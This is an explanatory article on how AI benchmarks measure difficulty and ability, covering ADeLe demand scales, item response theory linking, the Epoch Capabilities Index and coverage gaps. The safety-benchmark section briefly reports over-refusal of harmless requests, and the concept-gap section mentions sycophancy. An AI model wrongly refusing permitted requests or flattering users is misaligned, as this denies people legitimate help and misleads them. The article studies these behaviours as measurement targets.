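With every item rated, Zhou and colleagues could compare what a benchmark's designers say it measures with what its items require. They set two conditions. For an ability that the benchmark claims to measure, the average demand should be at least 2 and the standard deviation at least 1, so that the items cover a spread of levels. For every other ability, the average should be below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both counts. These are some of the results:

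| Benchmark | What it is said to measure | Scales with enough demand and spread | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied-science and social-science knowledge | 73.5% |
| TempReason | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge | 71.2% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation, including finding patient details | Attention and scanning | 88.0% |
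| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information | 34.4% |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving, analysis | Atypicality | 98.3% |

Six of the 20 benchmarks, including TruthQuest and the GRE and GMAT questions, didn't have enough demand and spread on any scale. The 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues shows that, across all the items, many scales have two peaks, one at level 0 and another at an intermediate level. Most benchmarks hardly test the ability in question, and the few that test it have many items around levels 3 and 4. Most benchmarks are at level 0 for understanding minds and for spatial reasoning.

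A benchmark can fail these conditions without being flawed. A test meant for a single difficulty band should have a narrow spread, which fails the first condition by design. Some of the results depend on how Zhou and colleagues translated the designers' claims into their own categories. They counted attention as something MedCalcBench measures without claiming to, though its designers do list extracting patient details, which sounds a lot like attention. The Civil Service Examination is a clearer case, because a developer who used it as the middle band of a reasoning test would partly be testing how much the model knows about law and society.

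The ratings also help explain some scores that look inconsistent. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 90.5% on GSM8K but only 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, though people describe both as tests of mathematical reasoning. Its ability scores for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K item has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while a typical OlymMATH Hard item has demands around 4 and sometimes 5. These two benchmarks differ mostly in difficulty, unlike GPQA and OlymMATH Easy.

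### Predicting success on new tasks

If demand levels capture what makes an item hard for a model, they should predict whether the model will solve items it has never attempted. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, to predict success from an item's demand levels and guessability. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's wording: a random forest that uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings) and a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

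They measured the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The preprint reports these averages, which give more weight to the more accurate models:

| Items to be predicted | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
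| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 demand levels predicted success as well as a fine-tuned Llama model that had read the whole question. The demand levels did better on unfamiliar tasks, which is also where a claim about the full difficulty range needs support. Their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, differing by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

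Still, an AUROC of 0.747 means that the predictor ranks a solved item below a failed one about a quarter of the time. The results were also weaker for reasoning models, which are the closest to today's systems. For GPT-4o, demand levels scored 0.826 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.740 for the fine-tuned Llama. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the scores were much closer, at 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. If a model solves most items even at level 5, the ratings do little to separate its successes from its failures.

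Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o, which isn't an accuracy and comes from familiar tasks. The AUROC was 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks.

It is unclear how many of the scales are needed for the predictions. The preprint reports that six of them gave comparably high predictive power, but the published paper says no subset comes close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. A short list of scales may predict average success but miss the unusual combinations of demands that cause particular failures.

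### Who wrote and applied the rubrics

Zhou and colleagues chose the 18 scales by drawing on psychology, studies of animal cognition and AI research, and another group might have divided ability differently. They acknowledge in the paper's supplement that all such classifications depend on culture. They deliberately didn't derive the scales from the results of existing models, because a new generation of models could make such scales obsolete. The drawback is that an ability nobody thought to include has no scale, and the battery's results can't reveal the omission. The scales only partly cover navigation and leave out images and robotics.

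The reliance on GPT-4o as the rater is easier to check. Five of the researchers rated 900 item-scale pairs, three people to each, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good. DeepSeek-V3 did nearly as well at 0.83, so the ratings don't depend heavily on one company's model. But the five researchers had helped develop the method, and they reported struggling with items beyond their expertise. GPT-4o was similarly limited, solving only 34.4% of the OmniMath problems whose demands it rated. Errors are probably most common at the highest levels, where accurate ratings matter most to a developer making a claim about research-level work.

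Zhou and colleagues also left out benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored above 75%. They later removed about 12% of the remaining items because two language models gave different verdicts on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. The second step reduces marking errors but may remove certain kinds of task.

All 15 models are now old. The strongest, o1 from December 2024, already answered 84.3% of the items correctly. Newer models would probably solve so many that most of their curves would barely decline within the tested range. The preprint proposes a second rubric, running from 5 to 10+, for items at the current top level. Until someone writes it and finds enough items to fill it, ADeLe can describe in detail how current models perform at the easier levels but can't locate the upper limits of their abilities.

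Even a complete set of scales would leave most combinations of levels untested. Six levels on each of 18 scales give about 100 trillion combinations, and 16,108 items can cover at most 16,108 of them. Many combinations never arise in practice, and some of the scales are correlated. The two highest correlations between demands, both above 0.8, involve the scale for learning and abstraction. But an evaluator still has to decide which untested combinations matter for the intended use.

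### Why scores rise together

One argument against using all these scales is that models that do well in one domain usually do well in others. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes benchmark scores as highly correlated, even across seemingly unrelated domains, which is why the institute can combine them into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. If one general ability explains all the scores, a strong result in mathematics would also be evidence about performance in law or medicine.

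Epoch AI offers two explanations. There may be a general factor, somewhat like IQ in people, or AI companies may simply work on many domains before each release, for example by buying training data for every one of them, so that separate improvements arrive together. Improvements would carry over to a domain that no company had worked on under the first explanation but not the second, and such a domain is also likely to be one that nobody has tested.

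There is some evidence that ability carries over. Models have improved at Epoch AI's puzzles from an undisclosed game, which companies are unlikely to have trained on, and they do nearly as well at a large programming task in rarely used languages as in common ones. Epoch AI is less sure what happens further from the training material, especially on work that is hard to check. Earlier statistical studies disagree on the number of abilities. According to the supplement to the ADeLe paper, Burnell and colleagues found three factors behind models' scores, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac found only one.

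A dominant common factor does justify ranking models by overall strength and making a rough guess at a model's average score on a new benchmark. The guess can still be well off. Suppose coding and law scores have a correlation of 0.9 across models, and law scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Predicting law scores from coding scores leaves a typical error of

20 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 9 points.

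That is enough to turn a predicted 92% into 83%. The correlation is also lower among models of similar strength. If the leading models' coding scores vary only a third as much as those of all models and the typical error stays the same, the correlation among them falls from 0.9 to about 0.57. Much of the higher correlation comes from differences between strong and weak models, which are of little help to a developer deciding whether one strong model has a gap.

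Scores can also correlate because a benchmark's hard items are demanding in several ways at once. If every item that requires advanced knowledge also requires advanced reasoning, the results can't show whether the two abilities are separate.

### No single safety ability

Scores on safety benchmarks, for example, don't all rise together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the answers of 192 language models to 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it answers truthfully or whether it wrongly refuses harmless requests. They used the two-parameter formula to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. Then, for the 134 models with complete data, they used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain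 the correlations among these estimates.

Three factors explained 77% of the variation between models and fitted the data well, whereas a single factor explained 47% and fitted poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors *refusal strictness*, *truthfulness* and *contextual harm*. Refusal strictness, a model's readiness to refuse harmful requests, was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01.

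Some of the benchmarks are even negatively correlated. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 with each other but between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on the first two and zero on the third. Its average would be 67%, the same as for a model that handles two thirds of the items correctly on each. A developer who wants to claim that a model is safe across a range would therefore have to set a separate pass mark for each quality.

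The factor names may not describe what the factors measure. AdvBench is meant to test refusal of harmful requests, as HarmBench is, but it fell into the contextual-harm group with a health benchmark. These two are the only benchmarks scored by searching answers for set phrases. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use language models as judges, and the two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of automatic scorer. The groups therefore match the scoring methods exactly, so some of the apparent separation into three kinds of safety could come from differences in scoring. The negative correlations are harder to explain this way, because they occur between benchmarks that all use language-model judges.

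Measuring three abilities needn't take many more test items than measuring one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered all three from fixed tests of 25 items each, less than 2% of the collection. A test this short can estimate where a model stands on the kinds of behaviour the eight benchmarks cover, but it can't reveal a kind that they all leave out.

### Finding concepts that no benchmark tests

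Topic labels show only roughly what a benchmark leaves out. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, instead used a language model's internal activity to look for concepts that benchmarks miss. They broke this activity into thousands of features with a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept, such as legal contracts or Premier League football. An automatic method then labels each feature.

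They fed benchmark questions to the model and recorded how strongly each feature responded. A concept's coverage in a benchmark is

its total response / the average total response of all concepts,

so a value of 1 means that the benchmark covers it as much as the average concept. They averaged this over ten benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, and called a concept missing if the result was below about 0.007. With Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts were missing, about 1% of the total. Many concerned law or the assistant's own role, such as its instructions and the limits of role-play.

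The same responses can show where a model is weak. Bohacek and colleagues averaged the model's scores on the items, giving more weight to those that activated a concept strongly. The weighted averages showed some weaknesses that other researchers had already documented, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An average can hide large differences between topics. Bohacek and colleagues cite an analysis of MATH in which a model scored 54% overall but between 27% and 74% on individual topics.

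A benchmark may leave out a concept because it is irrelevant to what the benchmark tests. A mathematics test doesn't need to cover football, for example, even though football was among the best-covered concepts in a collection meant to test mathematics, reasoning, factual accuracy and bias. Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge relevance, and it rated between 4.9% and 34.5% of the Llama concepts as relevant to any given benchmark. The method also can't find concepts that the autoencoder doesn't represent, so its list of gaps is incomplete by an unknown amount.

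The larger limitation for a claim about a difficulty range is that coverage doesn't depend on how hard the items are. A benchmark with a hundred easy questions about contracts covers the concept, even if it has no hard ones. Demand levels can reveal the missing hard questions, but only for demands that someone has written a scale for. The method also misses combinations, because it counts each concept separately. If a set of benchmarks has legal concepts only in simple factual questions and long chains of reasoning only in mathematics, both count as covered, though no item tests whether the model can reason through a difficult legal case.

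## Placing separate benchmarks on one difficulty scale

Suppose a model scores 95% on one mathematics benchmark and 27% on another. The second is harder for that model, but the two scores don't show how much harder, or whether the hardest items on the first are close in difficulty to the easiest items on the second. To tell whether the two difficulty bands touch, overlap or leave a gap, an evaluator first needs to put both benchmarks on the same scale, which is called *linking*.

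Psychologists faced this problem about a century ago. The Binet–Simon intelligence test of 1905 had a group of questions for each age from 3 to 13, but the age labels did not show how unevenly the questions were spread in difficulty. In 1925 Louis Thurstone worked out a way to put all the questions on one continuous scale. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a handbook chapter on test scores, he found the questions "unduly bunched at certain ranges and rather scarce at other ranges".

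### Shared items and shared test-takers

Two tests can be linked only through something they have in common, such as a set of shared questions. School systems use shared questions to follow pupils' progress from grade to grade, a practice called *vertical scaling*. The third-grade and fourth-grade tests each contain their own questions, plus a block that appears in both. If the shared questions are equally hard in both tests, any difference in the results on them must come from the pupils.

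In the tutorial *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs works through an example with simulated pupils in grades 3 to 6. Each grade takes 20 items and shares ten of them with the next grade. Briggs first fits the one-parameter formula to each grade separately, with the average ability in every grade set to 0. The ten items shared by grades 3 and 4 are 0.82 units easier on the fourth-grade scale than on the third-grade scale, so he moves the fourth-grade scale up by 0.82. The next two shifts are 0.57 and 0.40. Together, the three shifts put the average sixth-grader 1.78 units above the average third-grader, close to the simulation's true distance of 1.8.

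An error in one link carries over into every later one. If each link had an independent standard error of 0.05, the distance across three links would have a standard error of 0.05 × √3, or about 0.09. Fitting all the grades at once avoids the chain and gave nearly the same answer here, but it assumes one formula holds for every grade and every item.

Placing tests on one scale is harder with data from real pupils. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* shows, using data from a mathematics test for grades 3 to 7, that the grades look much further apart when the shared items come from the upper grade's material than when they come from the lower grade's. The measured distance between two tests therefore depends partly on which items they share. Moses cites a comparison of vertical scales to a "folding ruler" and warns that scores from different levels of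 such a scale aren't interchangeable.

When two tests are far apart in difficulty, a third test can link them. Norway tests numeracy in grades 5 and 8, and Raeder, Andersson and Olsen (2022) linked the two tests in *Numeracy across Grades* using a third test for grades 6 and 7.

The other option is to give both tests to the same people, which the National Academies call the single-group design. The resulting conversion between scores depends on who takes the tests. For example, American colleges use tables to convert scores on one admissions test, the ACT, into scores on another, the SAT. Moses reports that one such conversion differs for male and female students, largely because mathematics made up 25% of the ACT score and 50% of the SAT score.

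Separate AI benchmarks seldom share questions, so the link between them usually has to come from models that have taken more than one. It is easy to run the same models on several benchmarks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links subsets of a benchmark this way and notes that, in human testing, it is rarely feasible for everyone to answer every item.

### How the Rosetta Stone method works

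Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used shared models to place 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI, where several of them work, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

Ho and colleagues assign each model one capability and each benchmark one difficulty and one slope. They use the two-parameter formula from item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single item, because many benchmarks have published averages but no results for individual questions. Under this formula, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark whose items vary widely in difficulty should have a shallow slope, because models answer only a few more items correctly with each gain in capability.

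They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models, leaving out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. These scores are about a fifth of the 6,802 that would exist if every model had taken every benchmark. They had to estimate 253 unknown numbers from them, with only about five scores per unknown. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

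The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of whether a model can tell what a word in a sentence refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, which correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

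### Three models and two benchmarks

A small case can be solved by hand. Turning the formula around gives

ln(score / (1 − score)) = slope × (capability − difficulty).

The left-hand side is about 1 for a score of 73%, 3 for 95% and −1 for 27%. Only model B takes both benchmarks:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not tested |
| B | 95% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 73% |

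We set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, and assume that the hard benchmark's slope is also 1. Model A's capability is then 1 and model B's is 3. Since B scored 27% on the hard benchmark, it must be 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 4. Model C is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 5. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are about 5% for A on the hard benchmark and about 99% for C on the easy one. Without B, which took both benchmarks, their difficulties could be any distance apart.

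The common scale also shows which capabilities the two benchmarks measure well. With a slope of 1, a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% as its capability goes from 1.4 units below a benchmark's difficulty to 1.4 units above it. That range is −1.4 to 1.4 for the easy benchmark and 2.6 to 5.4 for the hard one. A model with a capability of 2 would score above 80% on the easy benchmark and below 20% on the hard one, so neither would measure it precisely. The benchmarks could still include items of difficulty 2, because a benchmark's average difficulty doesn't show how its items are spread.

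These estimates depend heavily on the assumption of equal slopes. Suppose model A takes the hard benchmark and scores 2%, which makes the left-hand side −3.9. B is 2 units more capable than A and its value is −1, so the slope is (−1 + 3.9) / 2 = 1.45. The hard benchmark's estimated difficulty then falls from 4 to about 3.7, and C's estimated capability falls from 5 to about 4.4. If both slopes are known, one shared model is enough to link two benchmarks. Estimating the hard benchmark's slope requires at least two shared models, and in practice more, because real scores are noisy.

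### Shared models at the ceiling and the floor

A link is only as good as the scores of the shared models. Suppose that each benchmark has 100 items, both slopes are 1, and one model takes both:

| Score on easy, hard | Estimated distance | One more easy item solved, one fewer hard | One fewer easy item solved, one more hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73%, 27% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 99%, 1% | 9.2 | no upper limit | 7.8 |

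A change of one item on each benchmark barely affects the distance in the first row but can make it infinite in the second. A model that gets everything right on one benchmark and everything wrong on the other shows that the other is much harder, but any sufficiently large distance would fit those scores. Adding more models with the same pair of scores doesn't help determine the distance.

Epoch AI's data does include better links. In its table of scores, a version of GPT-5 mini has 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME, and 19% on FrontierMath. Both scores are well away from the ceiling and the floor.

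A fitting program returns a distance whether or not the scores determine one, because it also uses penalties or starting assumptions. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version of the index treats a score of 100% as 99.9% and a score of 0% as 0.1%. In the simple calculation above, this rule alone would put the two benchmarks 13.8 units apart. Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This excludes models with only uninformative scores, but it doesn't guarantee a good link between any particular pair of benchmarks, because all four scores could come from benchmarks of similar difficulty.

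Some benchmarks have few models in common. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) examines an Epoch AI dataset of 588 models and 49 benchmarks, but the block it reports with no missing scores covers only 32 models and 4 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses 548 model configurations. Terminal-Bench and two other benchmarks of economically useful work each had scores for only 112 to 121 of them, while each core academic benchmark had scores for at least 400. A common scale doesn't need a complete table, because benchmarks can be linked through other benchmarks, but errors can build up across the links, as they do between school grades.

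*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, first fits ten anchor benchmarks. Each anchor links older and newer generations of models and still distinguishes between recent ones. The paper then holds the anchors fixed so that recent benchmarks with few scores can't distort the scale.

### Why the hardest benchmarks may look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their method probably somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks. Few models had done well on the newest ones, so most scores came from the flat bottom of the curve.

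An example shows how little such scores reveal. Two models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.5 take a new benchmark of 100 items, and the weaker one solves a single item. The estimated difficulty then depends on how many the stronger one solves:

| Solved by the stronger model | Estimated slope | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, so the difference between solving two items and solving four amounts to three years of progress. The errors are also lopsided. Solving two items instead of three raises the estimate by 1.2 units, while solving four lowers it by only 0.4. This is one way chance could make the estimates too high on average, although the penalty on extreme values tends to lower them.

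Later scores are consistent with the 2025 fit having overestimated difficulty. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest benchmarks in that fit, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the revised version. Astra scored well above 50%, so the revised tier's difficulty can be no higher than Astra's capability. But models have also improved since 2025, so a high score in 2026 is possible even if the 2025 estimate was right. The revision also complicates the comparison, because wrong answer keys lower scores, and a formula whose curve rises to 100% can easily count those lower scores as extra difficulty. Settling the matter would take a new fit that uses later models' scores on the original problems.

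### How well the fit predicts scores

The formula fits the 2025 data reasonably well. Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098, so a typical prediction is off by about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show broad progress over several years, but not to show whether a model meets a 90% pass mark.

A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve, so there was little reason to prefer either. The two can imply different distances between benchmarks, especially for scores near 0% or 100%.

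Several of their checks concern the models rather than the benchmarks. The ranking of models broadly matched users' experience. The capability estimates also tracked METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Both measures rise with newer models, so some agreement is expected. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks left out, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all of them. This supports the overall trend but doesn't confirm the distance between any two benchmarks.

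*Messier* (2026), a collection of results from tests of AI agents, applies the one-parameter formula to individual tasks, and its ranking agrees with the ECI's for 74 models. This outside check also covers only the ranking, because the two scales use different sets of benchmarks.

The largest prediction errors involve models with unusual strengths. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If most of the models tested on both benchmarks were Claude models, GeoBench would look harder relative to SWE-bench Verified than it is for other models. The same problem arises with the ACT and the SAT, and a single capability number can't represent these differences in strengths.

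Training aimed at a benchmark can also distort a link. In the three-model example, suppose that B scored 95% on the easy benchmark partly because it had practiced on very similar questions. Without that practice, it would have scored 88%, its estimated capability would be 2 instead of 3, and the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 3 instead of 4. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks for which major developers publish scores with those for which they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, which equals about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size.

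### The current index

The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark instead of a single estimate. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them, so these two models have no margin of error. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1-mini scores 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval covers roughly four months of progress. Epoch AI notes that values may shift slightly as new results arrive, even for models with no new scores.

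Benchmarks with few scores remain a problem. Epoch AI models the scatter of actual scores around the expected score with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. *The Price of Intelligence* reports that this kind of model had no best-fitting solution on its own data, and that the estimated scatter shrank toward zero on benchmarks with few scores. With only two or three scores, a curve can pass almost exactly through all of them, which makes the benchmark look free of noise. Epoch AI avoids this by assuming in advance that every benchmark has some noise, so the uncertainty it reports for a benchmark with few scores depends partly on that assumption.

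### What an index value supports

An index value can be converted back into an expected score on each benchmark in the fit. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles. The last row below applies the same formula to a higher value:

| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
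|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 156 | 70% | 90% |

A value of 156 doesn't prove that a model can handle everything below 156. Both benchmarks are more than 10 points below that value, but the model's expected score on WeirdML is only 70%. It would need a value of about 173 for an expected score of 90% there, and its actual score could still be different. If a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, Epoch AI's formula gives a typical variation of 6 percentage points around 90%.

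The difficulty of 145.4 also describes each benchmark as a whole. WeirdML's shallow slope suggests that its items vary widely in difficulty, but a slope can also be shallow because the benchmark depends on skills that general capability predicts poorly. The index can't distinguish between these explanations or show which items a model fails. It also weights questions unequally. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

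The formula also assumes monotonicity, so it can't be used as evidence of monotonicity. Suppose a school-level benchmark has a difficulty of 100 and a slope of 0.15. A model with an index value of 156 has an expected score of 99.98% on it. If the model makes careless mistakes and really scores 85%, the fit treats the shortfall mostly as noise, and the index value barely changes. If nobody runs the model on that benchmark, the data won't include the shortfall.

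## Finding and filling gaps in difficulty coverage

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each benchmark a single difficulty, but finding the gaps inside a benchmark requires a difficulty for each item. Sun and colleagues published item difficulty estimates for 25 popular benchmarks and measured the difficulty intervals that contain no items.

### Items in the wrong places

Sun and colleagues rescale the difficulties within each benchmark so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest is at 1. In a benchmark of n items, each item has a weight of 1/n at its own difficulty, and the difficulties between items have no weight. The benchmark can therefore give too much weight to some difficulties and none to others.

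To measure the first problem, they calculate the *Wasserstein distance* between the benchmark's spread of difficulties and the spread the evaluator wants. This is the average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the desired spread, using the least total movement. Suppose a benchmark has four items, at difficulties 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the evaluator wants them evenly spread at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The items would have to move 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.24.

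This distance limits how misleading a comparison of two models can be. If the difference between their success curves changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the difference between their benchmark scores is off by at most L times the distance, compared with a test that has the desired spread. MATH-500 has a distance of 0.164 from an even spread. With L = 0.5, the score difference could be off by up to 8.2 percentage points, so a model that leads by 5 points on MATH-500 might trail on an evenly spread test. This is the worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller.

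Ten of the 25 benchmarks are at least 0.10 from an even spread. Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread when nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ, though not for every benchmark. Any other spread gives less weight to some part of the scale, and the difference might be concentrated there. The weakness of this argument is that "even" depends on the units of difficulty. Stretching the upper half of the scale would make an even benchmark uneven without changing any questions.

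They also tried to even out the spread of difficulty by deleting items from crowded parts of the scale. For each of eight mathematics benchmarks, they compared its ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven. The deletions raised the average correlation from 0.890 to 0.930, while deleting the same number of items at random raised it to 0.895. Deletion may improve rankings, but it can't fill a gap and may widen one.

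### What the largest gap can hide

Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a difficulty interval no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring items, then in the worst case no statistical test on the benchmark can reliably detect the improvement, however often the evaluator reruns the items.

The proof uses a model that succeeds half the time at every difficulty. After further training, its success rate rises to 90% inside the largest gap and stays at 50% everywhere else. No item lies in the gap, so the results have the same distribution before and after training. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore detect this improvement only 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

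The theorem also shows that enough reruns will eventually detect an improvement in any interval wider than G, because such an interval contains at least one item. The test used in the proof compares each item's success rate before and after training and finds the largest rise. By its formula, detecting a 20-point improvement on a 30-item benchmark, with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, takes about 900 runs of every item before training and 900 after, though a more efficient test would need fewer.

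"Worst case" refers to where the improvement falls. The largest gap in AIME24, the 2024 edition of the AIME competition, is 0.179 wide. An improvement 0.1 wide fits entirely inside that gap only if its lower edge falls within a stretch of 0.079, out of a possible 0.9. If every position were equally likely, the gap would hide the improvement about 9% of the time.

For a range claim, the greater concern is a dip in the success curve, and a dip inside the gap does not show up in the results either. If the dip is wider than G, at least one item falls in it, but repeated runs of that item count as little more than one observation about the interval. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a model is equally likely to solve any two items of the same difficulty.

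### Gaps in 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues ran the same 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, on the 21 benchmarks that don't involve agents. Each model attempted the AMC and AIME competition problems 32 times, the other mathematics problems 8 times, and everything else 4 times. For four agentic benchmarks, they used public leaderboard results from 15 to 66 models, with one run per task. They then fitted the one-parameter formula to each benchmark separately.

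Eight of the 25 had a largest gap of at least 0.10. Small benchmarks have wide gaps even if nothing is wrong with their design, so the last column gives a comparison. If n points fall at random on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected width of the largest gap is

H(n + 1) / (n + 1), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

| Benchmark | Items | Largest gap | Expected for random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (school mathematics competition) | 40 | 0.217 | 0.105 |
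| AIME24 | 30 | 0.179 | 0.130 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 164 | 0.165 | 0.034 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 0.158 | 0.130 |
| SWE-bench-Mini (fixing software) | 50 | 0.149 | 0.089 |
| BBH-5 (logic puzzles with five objects) | 250 | 0.128 | 0.024 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.119 | 0.130 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.113 | 0.096 |

Six of the eight benchmarks have 50 items or fewer. AIME26's widest gap is slightly smaller than random points would be expected to leave, and random points would leave a gap as wide as AIME24's about one time in ten. Sun and colleagues point out that the five largest gaps in each of AIME24 and AIME25 cover about half the scale. This is close to what any 30-question exam would show, since 30 random points would leave about 45% of the scale in their five largest gaps.

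They anticipate this objection and reply that a gap in a small benchmark still hides any improvement that falls inside it. They are right, and an evaluator who relies on AIME24 alone should take this seriously. But the AIME's problem is mostly that it has too few questions, so adding more of the usual kind would help.

HumanEval and BBH-5 have gaps about five times as wide as expected. Across all the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found that the median gap was 3.85 times as wide as in a random even spread of the same size. An even spread is a demanding standard, because if difficulties bunch in the middle of the scale, the few items at either end are far apart. By a rough calculation, 164 difficulties drawn from a bell curve would have a largest gap of about 0.10 after the same rescaling, so bunching could explain much of HumanEval's 0.165.

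The gap widths are also uncertain, with standard deviations between 0.017 and 0.041 depending on the benchmark. AIME26 and CORE-Bench Hard are close enough to the 0.10 threshold that a new set of runs could put either one below it.

### Whether an improvement can hide in a gap

The theorem allows success curves of any shape. But in the one-parameter formula that supplies the difficulties, a model's ability determines its whole curve, so any improvement must appear at every difficulty. If a model's ability rises from 0 to 1, its success rate rises from 38% to 62% on items of difficulty 0.5, from 12% to 27% at difficulty 2, and from 88% to 95% at difficulty −2. Under this formula, a model can't improve only within a gap, so the only effect of a gap is that the evaluator loses some precision.

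The width of a gap depends on the formula as well as the results. A different formula could keep the items in the same order but change the distances between them, including G. This remains true if the formula only has to describe the reference models, which is one possible defence of it. Under that defence, the evaluator uses the reference models to arrange the items by difficulty and then lets a new model's curve take any shape along that scale. The approach is coherent, and people do something similar when they use exam results to rate questions and then give the questions to a machine.

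The appendices give statistical reasons for choosing the one-parameter formula. It did better than the two-parameter version on a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters for 21 of the 25 benchmarks. For the other four, the fitting program had trouble with the two-parameter version. Formulas with two or three separate abilities mostly failed to give stable results. With only 12 models for most benchmarks, this shows that the data can't support a more complicated formula, not that the simple one is true. The alternatives also give smooth curves that rise with ability, so none of them could represent a local dip.

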